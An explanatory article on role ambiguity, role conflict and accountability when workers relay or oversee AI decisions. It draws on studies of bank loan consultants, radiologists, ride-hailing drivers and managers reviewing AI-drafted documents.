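# Role ambiguity and role conflict in workplaces that use AI: who answers for AI advice and when workers should override it

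## Roles at work and what AI advice does to them

In some banks, the employee who meets a loan applicant no longer decides on the loan. Automated underwriting software assesses the application and approves or refuses it, and the employee tells the customer. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who use AI systems in finance, healthcare and management. One of them, a 21-year-old banker, said the system approves or denies the loan, "but I'm the person sitting in front of the customer", and customers ask her for the reason. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. He could offer the other little more than an apology.

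Organisational psychologists wrote about role ambiguity and role conflict long before banks had AI software. Role ambiguity means that workers do not know what others expect of them or what they will have to answer for. Role conflict means that workers face expectations that nobody could meet all at once. AI contributes to both because it adds a new source of expectations while the worker still answers for the result.

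AI recommendations are outputs that propose a decision or an action to a worker. Some are scores, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the worker has to decide what to do in response. Others are drafts, such as a letter or a medical note that the worker will send under their own name. A draft already includes a choice of what to do, so the worker can finish the job by signing it. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, also produce plans, which a worker may have to approve before the agent acts. The worker then has to judge steps that nobody has taken yet. The banker's refusal goes further than any of these, because the decision has already been made when it reaches her.

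### Roles and the people who send them

The usual vocabulary for describing roles at work comes from Robert Kahn and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who published a large study of stress in organisations in 1964. *Organizational Role Behaviour* (Bruck, 1970), a literature review for the Canadian government, sets out their scheme. A role is the set of activities that others expect of whoever holds a position in an organisation. The people who hold those expectations form the role set. They typically include a supervisor, the supervisor's own superior, subordinates and colleagues next in the flow of work, but also outsiders with a stake in the job, such as customers and suppliers. They act as role senders when they convey what they expect. Kahn and Wolfe compared an organisation to a fishnet, with jobs as the knots and expectations as the twine.

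What senders convey can differ from what the worker understands, so the Michigan group distinguished the sent role from the received role. Katz and Kahn later described a cycle called the role episode. A sender forms expectations and conveys them through information or pressure. The worker perceives them, more or less accurately, and then complies, resists or does something else. The sender judges how far the worker has complied and uses that judgment to start the next round. At this last step, a manager who sees an employee struggling with an instruction can find out why and change it.

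Kahn and colleagues paid special attention to what they called boundary positions, jobs in which part of the role set sits in another unit or outside the organisation. People in such jobs stand between groups that want different things, and they often lack formal power over the outsiders. The banker is a clear case, and she also lacks power over the bank's own system. Customers want a reason and a way forward. The loan officer in the same study said that educating clients had become part of the work, although the system's output might be only "no" or "refer with caution".

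The Michigan scheme has four kinds of role conflict, which Bruck illustrates from the older literature:

- Inter-role conflict arises between two positions that one person holds, as when a clinical researcher is also the patients' therapist.
- Intra-role conflict arises within a single position when members of the role set disagree. The standard example is the factory foreman, whom superiors and subordinates pull in opposite directions.
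- Intra-sender conflict comes from one sender whose demands rule each other out. A supervisor tells a worker to obtain material through the normal channels, which do not have it, and forbids the worker to go around them.
- Person-role conflict sets the job against the worker's own values, as with an executive under pressure to fix prices.

The supervisor's order shows how conflict differs from ambiguity, because the worker knows exactly what the supervisor wants but cannot do it. Similarly, suppose an insurer tells its claims handlers to close each file within ten minutes, but also to read every document in the file before accepting the payout that the software proposes, and the reading takes half an hour. Both rules are clear, so asking for clarification would not help. Now suppose the insurer drops the time limit but never says who answers for a wrong payout that a handler accepted. The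 handler then faces ambiguity without conflict, which the insurer could end with one sentence in the staff manual. Telling workers more resolves ambiguity, but conflict lasts until somebody gives up a demand or at least ranks the demands.

Neither role conflict nor role ambiguity was rare before workplaces had computers. In the Michigan group's national survey of male workers, nearly half reported being caught between two conflicting people or factions, and 15 per cent called this a serious or frequent problem. Pressure from superiors featured in 88 per cent of the conflicts. Role ambiguity concerned how supervisors would evaluate a person's work, the chances of advancement, the scope of responsibility and what others expected, and it was associated with high tension and low self-confidence.

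Scholars disagreed over whether contradictory expectations count as role conflict if the worker has not noticed the contradiction. Gross, Mason and McEachern, who studied school superintendents in the 1950s, held that they do not. This matters in practice because a questionnaire can measure only the received role. A clerk who has never noticed that the speed target conflicts with the checking rule will report no conflict, even though the rules contain one.

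### Measuring ambiguity and conflict

The questionnaire that most researchers adopted dates from 1970. In *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations*, Rizzo, House and Lirtzman tested it on managers and reported that the answers separated into two independent factors, one for role ambiguity and one for role conflict. It has 14 items, six on ambiguity and eight on conflict. One ambiguity item, quoted in QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a guide from a US centre for the child welfare workforce, is "I know what my responsibilities are"; disagreement counts towards ambiguity. A conflict item is "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people". McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a classroom adaptation, includes the ambiguity item "I feel certain how I will be evaluated for a raise or promotion" and the conflict item "I work with two or more groups who operate quite differently".

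These ambiguity items all describe good conditions and these conflict items all describe bad ones, so the two factors may partly reflect how readily people agree with positive or negative statements. Critics examined the wording in the early 1980s. Bowling and colleagues published newer scales in 2017, which Wright State University's *Role Stressor Scales* reproduces in full. Each scale has six items, three worded positively and three negatively. The ambiguity scale includes both "My job duties are clearly defined" and "The requirements of my job aren't always clear". One of the conflict items describes superiors who ask for two things "that can't both be done".

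By the early 1980s researchers had correlated measures of role conflict and role ambiguity with dozens of other variables, often with inconsistent results. Fisher and Gitelson (1983), in *A meta-analysis of the correlates of role conflict and ambiguity*, pooled 43 studies. They traced some of the inconsistencies largely to statistical artefacts, but other relationships seemed really to vary between samples. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, worked from 96 articles. For each pair of variables they averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight, and then adjusted the average for imprecise questionnaires and for samples with an unusually narrow range of scores. This adjustment changed the correlation between ambiguity and general job satisfaction from −.30 to −.46.

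| Corrected correlation with | Role ambiguity | Role conflict |
|---|---|---|
| General job satisfaction | −.46 | −.48 |
| Tension or anxiety | .47 | .43 |
| Intention to leave | .29 | .34 |
| Performance, as others rate it | −.12 | −.11 |
| Performance, as the worker rates it | −.37 | −.03 |
| Written rules and procedures | −.49 | −.11 |
| Autonomy | −.39 | .00 |
| Feedback from other people | −.58 | −.31 |
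| Participation in decisions | −.55 | −.37 |

Workers who face more role ambiguity or role conflict are less satisfied, more tense and more inclined to leave. The link to performance is weak. A correlation of −.12 accounts for little more than one per cent of the differences in how others rate people's work. Workers who are unsure what others expect of them do rate their own work much lower, but this may reflect their confidence more than the quality of their work.

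In the lower rows, the results for ambiguity and conflict differ. Workplaces with more written rules have clearly less ambiguity, but the average link between rules and conflict is too small to distinguish from zero. Jackson and Schuler also cite research in which written rules increased conflict among employees with strong professional norms, because the organisation and the profession required different behaviour. For clerical workers, by contrast, rules could help by specifying whose demands were legitimate. A hospital or law firm that responds to AI with a detailed policy might therefore expect its staff to understand their roles better but to feel as much conflict as before, or perhaps more.

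These figures need caution because almost all the studies were surveys at a single point in time, and an unhappy worker may describe everything about the job as unclear. A single average also doesn't fit every workplace. For ambiguity and general job satisfaction, 73 per cent of the variation between studies remained after Jackson and Schuler allowed for statistical artefacts. They also found that the measures of ambiguity and conflict were less independent than Rizzo and colleagues had found, with a corrected correlation of .42. A field experiment by Jackson provides better evidence on causes. She gave hospital nursing staff more participation in decisions, and the change was only weakly related to ambiguity and conflict after three months but moderately related after six. Her explanation was that participation gives workers information about what others expect, which reduces ambiguity,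 and influence over those expectations, which reduces conflict.

### When the sender is an algorithm

The senders in these questionnaires are people, groups or superiors. A worker who gets incompatible requests from a manager and a piece of software would have to decide whether the software counts as one of the "two or more people". Research on ride-hailing drivers addressed that question directly, since drivers get their instructions from an app for most of the working day.

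Page, Marabelli and Tarafdar (2017), in *Perceived Role Relationships in Human-Algorithm Interactions*, interviewed ten Uber drivers in the United States about managing customers, routes and fares through the app. The drivers attributed different roles to the app's algorithms, and experienced both ambiguity and conflict in doing so. Tarafdar, Page and Marabelli (2023), in *Algorithms as co‐workers*, extended the work to 15 interviews, 1,700 discussion threads from two drivers' forums and an analysis of Uber's web pages. Their resulting account treats the algorithm as the role sender and the driver as the role taker.

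A ride-hailing app can be treated as a role sender, even though an algorithm has no expectations of its own. A role sender need only convey expectations, and drivers receive the company's expectations on the screen, not from a person. This description is accurate as long as we remember that the company set those expectations and could change them.

This sender differs from a human supervisor in two ways. The first is that it combines several jobs. Algorithms of this kind allocate work, track how the worker does it and evaluate the performance, roles that Tarafdar and colleagues call entangled. In a taxi firm, a dispatcher might allocate the work and a manager evaluate it, and a driver could tell either of them that their demands clashed. Suppose instead that an app shows a route and also lowers a driver's standing when passengers complain, and a passenger insists on a different road. The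 driver then faces two clear demands from the same source, which is close to the intra-sender conflict of the 1964 scheme.

The other feature concerns the end of the role episode, when the sender learns how the message was received. The app records everything drivers do but not what they think about it. It records a refused trip the same way whether the driver was tired, thought the pick-up point was dangerous or misread the screen. Tarafdar and colleagues call this "broken loop learning". They add that there is no real dialogue between the two sides, that drivers cannot see how the outputs are produced and that overriding a directive is difficult. The drivers lack the two things that participation gave Jackson's nurses, information about expectations and influence over them.

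Companies may benefit from some of that ignorance. In September 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing firm Ola went to court in the Netherlands to learn how the company calculated their "fraud probability score", which can affect their pay (Tech Brew, 2020). Companies usually justify such secrecy as protecting trade secrets. Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher at Data & Society, gave Tech Brew another reason, which is that algorithmic control typically works because workers do not know how it functions. If she is right, role ambiguity in such jobs is partly a tool of management, and companies will not improve their documentation merely because someone points out that it is missing.

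The driver studies are small and qualitative. They show how an app can produce role ambiguity and conflict, but not how many drivers experience either. People who post on forums may well have more to complain about than those who do not. Ride-hailing is also an extreme case because drivers have almost no human managers. In an ordinary firm, the AI joins a role set full of people, and workers there can be confused about what the system itself is supposed to be.

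For *Beyond stuck in the middle*, Jünke and Möller (2026) interviewed 24 leaders, for 31 hours in all, and held three focus groups with employees. They asked about automated leadership agents, which are AI systems that take over tasks of human leaders. People within the same organisation expected such an agent to fill four roles: an algorithmic authority, a collaborative co-leader, an assistant to the human leader and an obedient operator. Jünke and Möller conclude that the agent ends up in middle management, with a high risk of role conflict and ambiguity.

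An agent might send a message proposing to move a deadline to Friday. The message is an instruction if the agent is an authority, the start of a discussion if it is a co-leader, and possibly a draft the leader has not yet seen if it is the leader's assistant. If the agent is an obedient operator, the employee could tell it to put the deadline back. An employee who guesses the role wrong may obey a suggestion or ignore an order, and two colleagues may guess differently about the same message. The interviews recorded what people expect of such systems, so the researchers inferred the risk of conflict rather than measuring it. The inference is reasonable because the four roles give the same agent incompatible amounts of power.

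### Authority, accountability and liability

How much power an adviser has is a question of authority, which everyday talk of "responsibility" mixes up with accountability and liability. Authority is the power to make a decision or change it. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision and bear its consequences, such as an awkward conversation, a bad mark on an appraisal or the loss of a client. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it.

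These three often fall to different people. After a medication error, a nurse may have to account for it to the ward manager and the family while the hospital pays the damages. A manufacturer may pay compensation for a faulty device without anyone there ever having to explain themselves to the patient. Role ambiguity can also affect each of the three separately. A doctor may know that the final diagnosis is hers but not how a court would treat her if she had relied on the software's suggestion or dismissed it.

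The banker is accountable, at least towards the customer, but has almost no authority. She cannot reverse a refusal, and she wanted the system to show her which "levers" she could pull to bring an application within its criteria. People at the bank chose the software and approved its criteria, and they could change either. Saying that the system has the authority is still fair shorthand, since the refusal comes from it and not from any employee. The people who could change the system are not at the desk when the customer asks why the application was refused. Liability is a separate question, which the banker's account of her work does not settle.

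A radiologist in the same study described the opposite arrangement. The software flags possible abnormalities on a scan, but "we make the final call", and the radiologist answers for that call. Lee and colleagues use this contrast to sort workplace AI into assistants, arbiters and managers, according to who issues the decision and who has to justify it. Both workers must be able to defend what follows from the machine's output, but the radiologist can overrule it, while the banker has to tell the customer no even when she disagrees.

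## Who decides and who has to answer

### Three positions for the AI

Lee and colleagues would call the radiologist's software an assistant and the banker's an arbiter. Their remaining category, the manager, covers systems whose output becomes the action a workplace expects. A crew member at a chain business described scheduling software of this kind as "like a new manager" and said that someone now comes in once a week to check that the crew follow it. A recruiting director described a milder version, in which his team starts from the AI recommendation and usually goes along with it, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why to the others.

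An AI assistant and an AI manager can use the same technology, since both may only make recommendations. Lee and colleagues distinguished them by what happens when a worker rejects the output. Doctors weigh suggestions and reject some as an ordinary part of their profession, whereas the recruiting director has to justify a rejection. A diagnostic program would therefore change from an assistant to a manager if the hospital began to require a written reason for every disagreement.

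| | Assistant | Arbiter | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Software that flags abnormalities on a scan | Automated approval of loans | Shift scheduling, ranking of job candidates |
| Who issues the decision | The clinician | The system | The system sets the default and workers carry it out |
| Who can change it | The clinician | Hardly anyone at the branch | A worker who is ready to defend the change, or a superior |
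| Who faces the person affected | The clinician | The banker | For a hire, the recruiter; for a shift, the worker is the person affected |

The clinicians had the most power over the decision, but the radiologist would have liked the software to warn him when the thickness or angle of the image slices, or a mismatch with the training data, made its search for a bleed less reliable. He makes the final call without that information.

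Two branch managers at the banks described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the system's decision did not fully reflect these circumstances, but even as managers they had few ways to record such facts or change the result. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an explainer-of-record, the human through whom an institution answers for its software's decisions.

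A scheduling system's decisions directly affect the workers. One crew member wondered why, of three people who started at 4.30, the same colleague was always at the bar. He guessed that the software favoured whoever was faster, but he could not find out, and he had much less contact with managers than before. A supply chain analyst, however, said that when people ignore the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else". One worker's exception can change everybody's shift, so some limits on overriding a schedule are reasonable.

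Lee and colleagues call the banker's situation accountability–authority asymmetry, in which a worker stays accountable for an outcome although the decision has moved, wholly or partly, to the AI. The asymmetry is nearly total for the banker and absent for the radiologist, who both makes the decision and answers for it. The recruiting director falls in between. He can still pick another candidate, but he has to defend that choice, which he would not have to do if he followed the recommendation, so he has lost some authority even though no rule takes it away. The asymmetry can exist even when the AI is right, as when a banker must explain a sensible refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

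Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist but not how common they are. Lee and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers in the United States, and nobody they interviewed was over 47. A bigger problem is that the AI's position never varied within an industry. It was an assistant for all six clinicians, an arbiter for all five finance workers and a manager for all five people in the management group, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of its position from the effect of the industry. Bankers may want reasons they can pass on to customers because software makes the decision, or because their job consists of talking to customers.

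### Loan consultants who hid the system

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) reports much longer fieldwork in Germany on the same position. Mayer observed the work at a bank with about 135,000 employees for about 31 days between January 2019 and January 2025, and spoke to 55 loan consultants and 15 customers.

The consultants used to have considerable discretion. In a borderline case they could grant the loan at a higher interest rate, and they explained refusals in terms that a customer could follow, such as high existing debts. In 2017 management decided to rely entirely on a predictive AI tool, expecting more consistent decisions and fewer defaults. Consultants now enter the customer's data and click "make a decision". The tool either refuses the loan or grants it and sets the conditions, and the consultants cannot override the result. A refusal comes with a page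 of bullet points that is supposed to help them explain it.

The page often did not help. One consultant could not understand why the tool had rejected someone with an above-average income and no debts, even after reading the stated reason, "unstable financial situation". Consultants seldom admitted to customers that they did not understand a decision. They kept the screen turned away and gave their own reasons, drawn from when they had made the decisions themselves. One found it convenient to say that inflation had led to new income thresholds, adding, "How should the customer know?" Mayer watched another tell a customer that the problem was his credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry the customer did not know about.

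Mayer and colleagues call this masking. The consultants feared that customers who saw how little they contributed would apply online instead, and one spoke of "rationalizing myself out of the equation". They were trying to protect their jobs, and perhaps their pride, after management had taken away their main task.

Customers suffered first, since someone who hears the wrong reason for a refusal may try to correct a credit record that had nothing to do with it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), an account of the same research, reports that several customers noticed the officers' confusion when they asked follow-up questions, and that some moved to a competitor. By 2025 a manager at the bank worried that customers would see no value in a branch and go straight to a digital bank, which the consultants had hoped to prevent.

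We can't tell from fifteen customers how much business the bank lost, or whether people would have stayed if the consultants had shown them the AI's bullet points. The study tells us more about why masking continued. Most customers applied for a loan once, or a few times over several years, and felt unqualified to argue. "I guess you know best," one said. They then tried elsewhere, and the consultants heard few complaints and saw no reason to change.

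Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with a biotechnology company where an AI tool had also taken over workers' decisions. The company's seed sorters used to judge seed by eye and hand. The tool evaluated and sorted it immediately, so they had no chance to intervene. They too hid the tool's role at first. When supply chain managers asked why so much of a batch had gone to waste, the sorters blamed the colour, whether or not that was why the tool had rejected the seed.

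These clients, however, were colleagues who came back and complained that "colour" did not tell them which country to send a batch to. The sorters started studying the machine's images, learned which patterns might mean that some seeds would come up late, and eventually showed them to the managers in weekly meetings. They still could not override the machine, but they could explain accurately and usefully what it had done. The two workplaces differ in too many ways to credit the meetings alone. Even so, the sorters' experience suggests that workers who lose the power to decide need not hide the system, provided that they can learn how it works and hear when an explanation fails.

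Automated lending can still allow exceptions. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, interviewed lending staff whose software gives a traffic-light signal. Front-desk employees have no say when the data are clear, but unclear cases, marked yellow, go to a risk analyst. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who he never thought could get a mortgage, until a caseworker told him to process their application manually. The customer still deals with someone who does not make the decision, but that person can at least pass the case to someone who can.

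### Whom managers hold responsible

Everyone at the German bank knew who had to talk to the customer. It is less clear who should answer for a serious mistake, and managers disagree about it. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), published on 13 October, presents the fourth annual survey by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school and GBK Collective, a market research firm. The survey covered 1,416 leaders and employees of US enterprises, according to the press release, Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

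Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports how survey respondents answered when researchers asked who is responsible for an AI agent's consequential error. About a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure. On these figures, two respondents picked at random would give the same answer only about one time in five.

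Most of these companies do not let AI act alone. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh relaying a Bloomberg story on the survey, reported that 48 per cent of managers let AI do work that a person must approve first. Another 35 per cent use it for suggestions or drafts and leave the final decision to people. Only 17 per cent let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks. Even so, only a quarter of respondents would make the employee who uses the agent answer for a serious error.

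Companies may differ on who is responsible even if each has a clear rule. One firm may hold the manager accountable, and another the risk team. But Jeremy Korst, who co-led the research, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is accountable, they most often reply that they have not thought about it. That gives some reason to doubt that clear rules explain the split. People who agree may also have given different answers because they interpreted "responsible" differently. A respondent who chose the vendor could have been thinking of liability, and one who chose the employee could have meant the duty to explain what happened.

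An incident described in Entrepreneur shows how each answer can be reasonable. An employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions caused the bot to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee made the mistake, but a manager may have approved the project, and someone responsible for risk could have insisted on a limit to how many messages the bot sent before a person looked at them. The story comes from Leeron Walter, an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, which may explain its emphasis on the employee's error.

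### The last person to touch the decision

A company could end the disagreement by making the last person who touched a decision answer for it. This rule nearly always identifies someone, requires little investigation and gives whoever signs a reason to check the decision first. At the German bank, however, it would make the consultant who clicked "make a decision" answerable, even though the click had no influence on the outcome.

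The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone" in 2019, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what the system did. In this case, the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, which come out largely unharmed.

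The dispute over nH Predict, a tool used by the US health insurer UnitedHealth, raises this possibility. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the tool denied care that physicians had approved, and that the insurer kept using it despite knowing that it had a 90 per cent error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If so, any wrongful denial was formally a reviewer's decision, but whether the reviewers should answer for it depends on what they could do in practice when the tool and the physician disagreed.

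Giving workers a way to intervene may also bring them more blame. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes four experiments in which people preferred a system with a manual mode, even when the AI mode was more efficient and the manual mode cost extra. But having a manual mode also increased how much the human was blamed. A company that adds an override button its staff rarely have time to use might therefore make them look more at fault without giving them much more control.

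Well-meant rules can have a similar effect. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed a panel of AI experts, and 72 per cent agreed that governance is bound to fail if it treats AI agents as making their own decisions. Amit Shah, a panellist who runs Instalily.ai, said such language enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles accepts that companies can hide behind an agent's supposed autonomy, but argues that naming a single human owner may move the blame to an employee who signed off on a system they did not design and had little power to stop.

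Elish's term "crumple zone" is a useful warning that workers can be blamed for outcomes they had little control over. It does not excuse a radiologist who had plenty of time, a clear image and the final say but never looked at the scan. The term doesn't specify how much control a worker must have for blame to be fair, so judging particular cases requires a separate standard.

### Conditions for fair accountability

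Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer such an account. Their group, which includes computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, wanted to know when a human who supervises an AI system actually reduces its risks. They propose four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For an AI tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the provider.
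- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

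Sterz and colleagues do not count what they call pseudo-options as causal power, because these only seem to let a person influence the system. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. The "make a decision" button at the German bank comes close to this, although the consultants there knew that the choice was not theirs.

Sterz and colleagues link oversight to accountability by arguing that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The distinction makes sense. A reviewer who could see that a refusal was wrong and could have stopped it, but did not care, is a poor overseer and fully to blame. A reviewer who cares but has no power to change the decision cannot prevent the refusal and is not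 to blame for it.

This is a better test than asking who handled the decision last. The German consultants lack causal power, and usually epistemic access as well, so it would be unfair to make them answer for a refusal. The radiologist normally meets all the conditions, except perhaps when poor image quality makes the software less reliable in ways he cannot see. A claims handler who has ten minutes for a file that takes half an hour to read has the power to refuse a payout but not enough time to learn whether refusing would be right. Because workers have different degrees of knowledge and power, their share of responsibility for the outcome should vary accordingly.

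Ignorance complicates the test, because some workers are responsible for not knowing. The handler who had half an hour and spent it on something else also lacked the relevant knowledge, but would have a much weaker excuse. So would a worker who skipped the training on the system's known errors. To judge fairly, a company has to ask both what the worker knew at the time and whether they could reasonably have found out more.

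The conditions also apply to each act separately, so a worker can be blameless for a decision and still answerable for how they presented it. The consultant who cited a non-existent entry in a customer's credit history had no power over the refusal, but he chose what to tell the customer. He could have admitted that he did not understand the reason. His employer had put him in a position where that admission felt dangerous, which counts in his favour, but the explanation was still his own and not the AI's.

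### Why somebody still has to answer

Defenders of the last-person rule can reasonably reply that software cannot lose its job or feel ashamed, so if no person answers for a decision, nobody does. The title of Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’*, sums up the concern. Some organisations already let some blame shift to the AI, and Accounting Today cites a Boston University study suggesting that they do so more when they describe it as a digital employee. The worker at the desk is an obvious person to hold responsible instead, because they are often the only one who has met the customer and may be the only one who knows that the bankruptcy followed a natural disaster.

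Accountability can also make people more careful. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Greater proficiency with AI did not reliably reduce it, and in a study of clinical decision support, people with moderate knowledge relied on the system too much.

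Accountability of that kind works by giving people a reason to check, which helps only if they can act on what they find. A loan consultant who had to answer for the accuracy of the AI's refusals could not correct them, and the pressure might well lead the consultant to invent more convincing reasons for them.

The worker's closeness to the case is a better argument, but it supports only the part of accountability that involves explaining. A banker who knows about the natural disaster is well placed to report it and to tell the customer honestly what the bank has decided and what she does not know, and she ought to do both. That does not mean she should get a bad appraisal if the refusal turns out to be wrong, since the people who set the criteria and left her no way to record the disaster had far more influence over the decision.

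Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". She says an executive who approves an AI agent's role answers for that design, and an employee who reviews one exception answers for the decision they are actually able to make. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of Archive360, holds the company that deploys an agent accountable for how it is used, though he accepts that the provider may share responsibility for a defect. The principle is sound because the deploying company chooses which actions the agent may take without approval, though software companies also have an interest in promoting it.

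Dividing responsibility in this way can weaken it. SmarterArticles mentions a conceptual framework in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility shrinks across the steps of an agent's work until nobody seems to hold much of it. A single named owner would guard against that. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, told ITPro that a workflow should not run if nobody's name is on it. ITPro adds that the owner must have the authority to change or suspend the workflow. Without that authority, the owner could be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

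Under such a division, the employee at the retailer would answer for the faulty instruction, and whoever let a bot write to customers without a check would answer for how far the damage spread. The managers who gave the Wharton researchers three different answers may each have been thinking of a different one of these decisions.

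## What unclear responsibility does to checking and to workers

When nobody has settled who answers for an AI system's mistakes, the people who are supposed to catch them may check less carefully. Emma Wiles of Boston University and a team from Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) research institute tried to measure this by giving managers identical documents to check and changing only the description of who had written them.

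### The same documents under three labels

Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a team's survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Of these, 31 per cent said their organisation already presents AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 per cent said it lists AI agents on its organisation chart or work chart. The team then ran an experiment and collected 813 usable responses.

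Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a draft that they mark as preliminary, describe the design in more detail. Human resources managers received five job descriptions and finance managers five budget documents, all with errors that the researchers had planted. They had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. A random draw decided which introduction each manager read:

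- AI tool: the manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- AI employee: the author was ALEX-3, an AI system that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- Human employee: the author was Alex, a person who had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they were checking the output of an AI tool caught about 41 per cent of the planted errors, and those with ALEX-3's documents caught almost the same share. Under every label, the average manager missed more than half of the errors, which may be a bigger worry for companies than the label itself.

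The label did matter for managers whose firms already list AI agents on a chart. The table shows how they responded to the labels "AI tool" and "AI employee". The last column gives the effect of replacing "AI tool" with "AI employee" in all other firms, where none of these changes was statistically significant.

| | AI tool label, firms with AI agents on a chart | AI employee label, same firms | Change in other firms |
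|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | about 30% | +1.5 points |
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 | +0.015 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | about 72% | −3 points |
| Responsibility they gave themselves, out of 100 | 51 | about 42 | +0.5 |
| Responsibility they gave the AI system, out of 100 | 19 | about 27 | +2 |

The researchers report a 16 per cent fall in error catching, based on the drop in the accuracy score, and a 44 per cent rise in requests for review. The human label did not have the same effect. Managers in these firms checked Alex's documents slightly better than the tool's, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

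### Why some reports say 18 per cent

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of the team's article in Harvard Business Review, says that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors. The difference from 16 per cent probably comes from the choice of measure. The 16 per cent refers to a score called F1, which combines recall, the share of planted errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors:

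F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a document set contains 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which are wrong. Precision, the share of flagged passages that are wrong, is 0.7. Recall, the share of errors the manager finds, is 0.35. F1, which combines the two, is about 0.47, and it falls when the manager misses errors or flags correct passages. In the firms that list AI agents, F1 fell by 0.069 from 0.44, or 16 per cent, and recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19 per cent. BCG's figure is close to the fall in recall and also refers to errors identified, but BCG does not explain the calculation.

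BCG's summary attributes the result to "a study of more than 1,200 managers", but the effect appeared only among the roughly one in four whose firms list AI agents on their organization charts. This omission matters more than the two percentage points. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, a Fortune article, similarly describes the whole group that read about an AI employee as finding fewer errors. A manager at a firm with no AI agents on its chart could read either account and expect an effect that the experiment did not find in such firms.

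### How much the subgroup result can bear

A result that appears in one part of a sample but not in the whole should be treated with caution. If 23 per cent of the managers in the experiment came from firms with listed agents, each label was tested on only about 60 of them. Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will also find some group in which a treatment seems to work. Wiles and colleagues did have a theoretical reason to divide the sample this way, because they expected the phrase "AI employee" to mean something only where a company had made it official. They also tested whether managers' daily use of AI, work in the technology industry or firm size produced the same pattern, and none did.

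The difference between the two kinds of firm is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for the accuracy score and the share of errors caught, at the stricter 1 per cent level for requests for review, and only at the 10 per cent level for the shift in responsibility. The evidence that managers blamed the AI more is therefore weaker than the evidence that they asked for more help, although press accounts tend to lead with the finding about blame.

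The experiment randomly assigned the labels, but it didn't randomly assign managers to firms. Companies with AI agents on their charts were more often very large, and their managers tended to be less senior. Something about these managers other than the charts might have made them respond to the label. So the experiment gives some evidence that the label weakens checking in such firms, but it doesn't show that adding an agent to a company's chart makes its managers careless.

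The introductions also differed in how long the AI had been in use, not only in job title. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people may reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not check his documents less carefully than the tool's.

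Wiles thought that managers in these firms checked their AI agents' work less because they felt the job was already not theirs. "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good," she told the trade publication HCAMag in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The managers also asked for second opinions more often, which they would have had little reason to do if they trusted the documents.

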